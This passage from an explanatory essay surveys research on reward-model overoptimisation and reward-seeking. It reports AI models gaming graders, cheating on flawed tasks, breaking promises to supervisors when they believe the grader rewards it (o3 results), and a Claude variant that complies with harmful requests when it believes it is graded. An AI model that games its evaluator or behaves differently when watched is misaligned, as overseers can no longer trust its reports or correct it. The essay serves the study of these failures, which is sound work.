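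β fell smoothly as reward models grew larger. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones brought no improvement. When Gao and colleagues replaced the agent with one five times as large, its true quality peaked at almost the same distance. This is mildly reassuring because a more capable agent might have exploited the evaluator sooner, but they compared only two sizes. They also warn that their agents were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and that the formulas may fail for agents that can.

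Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the data, for example, a reward model may keep favouring length far past the point where it helps. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors quality keeps rising with the score. Under some simplifying assumptions, their formula also predicts that covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final quality, so each further round would help less.

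The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the agent directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold evaluator. Correcting for answer length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

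Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat training as a choice among many answers whose qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others, so the agent can do no better than to pick the best of those 2M. The KL divergence K that the developers allow sets a second limit. Together these give

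gain in true quality ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2M)).

Because of the logarithm, adding data helps only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%. In the experiments, a gold evaluator with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons for reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, while a straight line explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth.

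Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the agent move further only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They assume that someone chooses the pairs in advance, without knowing which answers are good. An oversight league instead adds the outputs that fooled the evaluator, which may be more useful per label. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of adaptive data collection to future work.

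### Low average error and bad behaviour

Developers usually measure an evaluator's accuracy as an average over data like its training data. Lukas Fluri and colleagues, in work for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, asked when a low average error guarantees that the best-scoring behaviour is good. They measure how bad an agent's behaviour is by its regret:

regret = (best possible value − value achieved) / (best possible value − worst possible value).

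A perfect agent has a regret of 0 and the worst possible agent a regret of 1. Let R(s, a) be the true reward for action a in situation s, R̂(s, a) the reward model's estimate, and D(s, a) the share of the training data that consists of that action in that situation. The developers choose the largest average error they will accept, ε, and the regret they want to stay below, L. The training data are "safe" if every reward model that satisfies

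average over D of |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| / (range of R) ≤ ε

gives its highest total reward only to behaviour with a regret below L. In other words, the result has to be good however the remaining error is spread over the possible actions.

If the data include every possible action in every situation, some ε is small enough to make them safe. Fluri and colleagues proved that it is sufficient to have

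ε < c × (smallest value of D) × L / √2,

where c depends on the task and is at most 1. If the rarest action makes up a millionth of the data and the developers want a regret below 10%, this condition requires an average error below 0.00000007 of the range of rewards. The proof leaves little room for a weaker requirement, because the bound is tight to within a factor of √2.

In practice, developers settle for a larger error, and then many realistic datasets are unsafe. Suppose some bad behaviour, with a regret of at least L, uses only actions that together make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can give those actions the maximum reward and be exactly right about everything else. Its average error stays below ε, but the bad behaviour gets the highest score. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Its training data contain many harmful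 answers with low rewards, but almost none in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model could rate harmful answers in that style highly with hardly any effect on its training error.

Adding the emoji answers to the data would fix that one error. But if ε is 1% and there are more than 100 harmful styles that don't overlap, no dataset is safe, because at least one of the styles must make up less than 1% of the data.

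These worst-case results prove that a dangerous reward model can have a low average error, but Fluri and colleagues do not establish how often training produces one. The results also assume that the agent finds the highest-scoring behaviour. An agent that learns from its own attempts may never try the emoji style and so never discover the error. A stronger search makes the worst case more relevant, as comparing more letters did in the example with one misjudged letter in 1,000.

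### What limits on drift achieve

Fluri and colleagues proved that the usual penalty for moving far from the starting behaviour, which is proportional to the KL divergence, does not remove the problem. Data drawn from the starting agent are still unsafe if, for every question, there is some bad answer that the agent is sufficiently unlikely to give.

If an answer is rare enough, a reward model can overrate it by more than the KL penalty with almost no effect on the average error. An agent that always gives an answer its earlier version gave with probability p has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from that version, which is 13.8 for a one-in-a-million answer and 27.6 for a one-in-a-trillion answer. The penalty only doubles between the two, although the second answer is a million times rarer in the training data.

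A fixed cap on the KL divergence gives more protection, because it limits how often the agent can produce rare answers. With a cap of 2, at most 18% of the agent's answers can be of a kind that used to occur once in a million, and with a cap of 0.1, at most 1.2% can. The cap doesn't limit how harmful those answers are, and it also restricts the benefits of training. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the agent can improve by at most 2 standard deviations under the looser cap and 0.45 under the tighter one.

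In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. At any given distance from the initial model, agents trained with and without the penalty were about equally good, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. Stopping early works well only if developers can tell where quality peaks.

### Agents that don't aim at the score

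The agent described so far searches for whatever the evaluator scores highest. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that developers should not build agents that aim for high evaluations, and that searching for an evaluator with no exploitable errors is therefore misguided.

Turner imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could raise a child who cares about what she would judge to be hard work, or one who cares about working hard. The first child gains from any trick that wins her approval, so she must rate real work above every trick the child could think of. The second child may misjudge which study habits are effective, but has no reason to look for ways to exploit anyone's mistakes.

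Turner uses "value" to mean something that influences decisions, not a formula that the agent tries to maximise. Values of this kind can be imprecise without leading to disaster. For example, someone who likes sweets has many small habits that lead to eating them, and would still like sweets after losing a few of those habits. Similarly, a student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well.

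The selection effect still applies when an agent chooses among its own plans, since the plan that looks best is often one that the agent overrates. Turner expects this to cause only ordinary mistakes. An agent that wants to make diamonds, and can reflect on its own thinking, will predict that looking for plans that mislead it would lead to fewer diamonds, so it won't look for them. If an agent instead wants high evaluations of its diamond-making, it has a strong reason to look for plans that mislead its evaluator.

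Turner does not object to rewards in training. For example, Turner suggests rewarding a pretrained model for collecting diamonds, in the hope that it comes to value the diamonds themselves.

The main reply, from a commenter on a related post by Turner, is that an imperfect evaluator used in training still shapes what the agent comes to value. If the evaluator of hospital letters sometimes rewards a convincing letter with a wrong dose, the agent may come to value convincing letters. It would then be working towards something its developers did not want, and might fight them for the resources to do it, even though it was not trying to fool anyone. The commenter also saw an advantage in an agent that cares about evaluations, because people don't have to decide everything beforehand. If they are unsure whether diamonds or sapphires are better, they can give the highest evaluation to plans that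 help them find out.

Another commenter defended Turner's view by arguing that more has to go right with an agent that cares about evaluations. Such an agent needs both that motive and an evaluator that withstands anything the agent can invent, while an agent that cares about the work needs only the right motive. The commenter agreed that training could instil the wrong motive in either case, and that evaluators would probably remain important in training. The critic still thought it unclear which kind of agent was better.

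Turner's argument lowers the accuracy an evaluator needs. The evaluator only has to judge the behaviour that occurs in training well enough to instil the right motive, which is much easier than judging everything a future agent could think of. But underdetermination also arises in the agent, because good rewards don't determine which motive it develops. An agent that wants to write good letters and one that wants high scores will write the same letters as long as the evaluator rewards good ones. The difference in motive becomes harmful when the evaluator makes a mistake.

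### When training favours pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever in the network led to rewarded actions. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, gives the example of a circuit that makes an AI system grab nearby trash. If grabbing trash brings a reward, training strengthens that circuit. Training can equally strengthen a motive to take whatever action the system believes will bring a reward.

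An equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes which traits spread. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, then

change in a trait's frequency = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward.

Suppose an agent thinks about its grader in half of its attempts, and those attempts earn a reward 80% of the time while the others earn one 60% of the time. Dividing the covariance (0.05) by the average reward (0.7) shows that the share of attempts in which the agent thinks about the grader rises by about 7 percentage points, from 50% to 57%. If both kinds of attempt did equally well, that share would not change. An accurate evaluator can therefore remove the advantage of thinking about the grader, but it doesn't make the habit less common.

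*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation in a small simulation that rewards only the quality of actions. A trait that never affected the reward became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and rarer when it tended to accompany poor ones. Traits that no action displayed could not spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to find when training favours reward-seeking. In this model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough variety makes it dominant even if it starts out very rare. Working out what the grader rewards can help on every task, unlike a trick that works on only one.

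*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for this motive in OpenAI's model o3. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker and a model that wants to do the task behave alike when the grader rewards the task, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs about the grader. They took versions of o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. For the other, they described the reverse. The researchers used documents because a model might not believe a statement in its instructions, or might recognise it as a test.

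Both copies then had to choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences about programming style more closely. Their choices between other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed much less. Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and versions of it that other researchers had trained to cheat. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 points on average and the cheating versions' behaviour by 86.

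Højmark and colleagues expect this motive to be hard to train away. A model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards, and does it, earns full reward, so training has nothing to correct. If developers penalise a bad action, the model may learn only that this grader penalises that action.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. Such training therefore does not inevitably produce reward-seeking, but Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what caused it in o3.

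The essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of the language model Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. Many of the tasks were faulty or impossible, so cheating was often rewarded. The resulting model cheated on graded tasks. In ordinary conversations it still refused harmful requests, as the normal model does, but it could comply when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. The flawed graders had shaped the model's behaviour, as Turner's critic would expect, but mainly in situations that looked like grading. A model like this may need an evaluator without exploitable errors only when it believes it is being scored, and a much less accurate one may be enough the rest of the time.

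An oversight league might encourage reward-seeking more than ordinary training does. Each retraining changes which letters score well, so a habit of writing short, warm letters soon stops earning reward. An agent that works out what the current evaluator rewards can score well in every round. So can an agent that writes good letters, provided that each new evaluator can distinguish them from bad ones. None of these studies measured reward-seeking in an agent trained against a changing evaluator, so the size of this effect is unknown.
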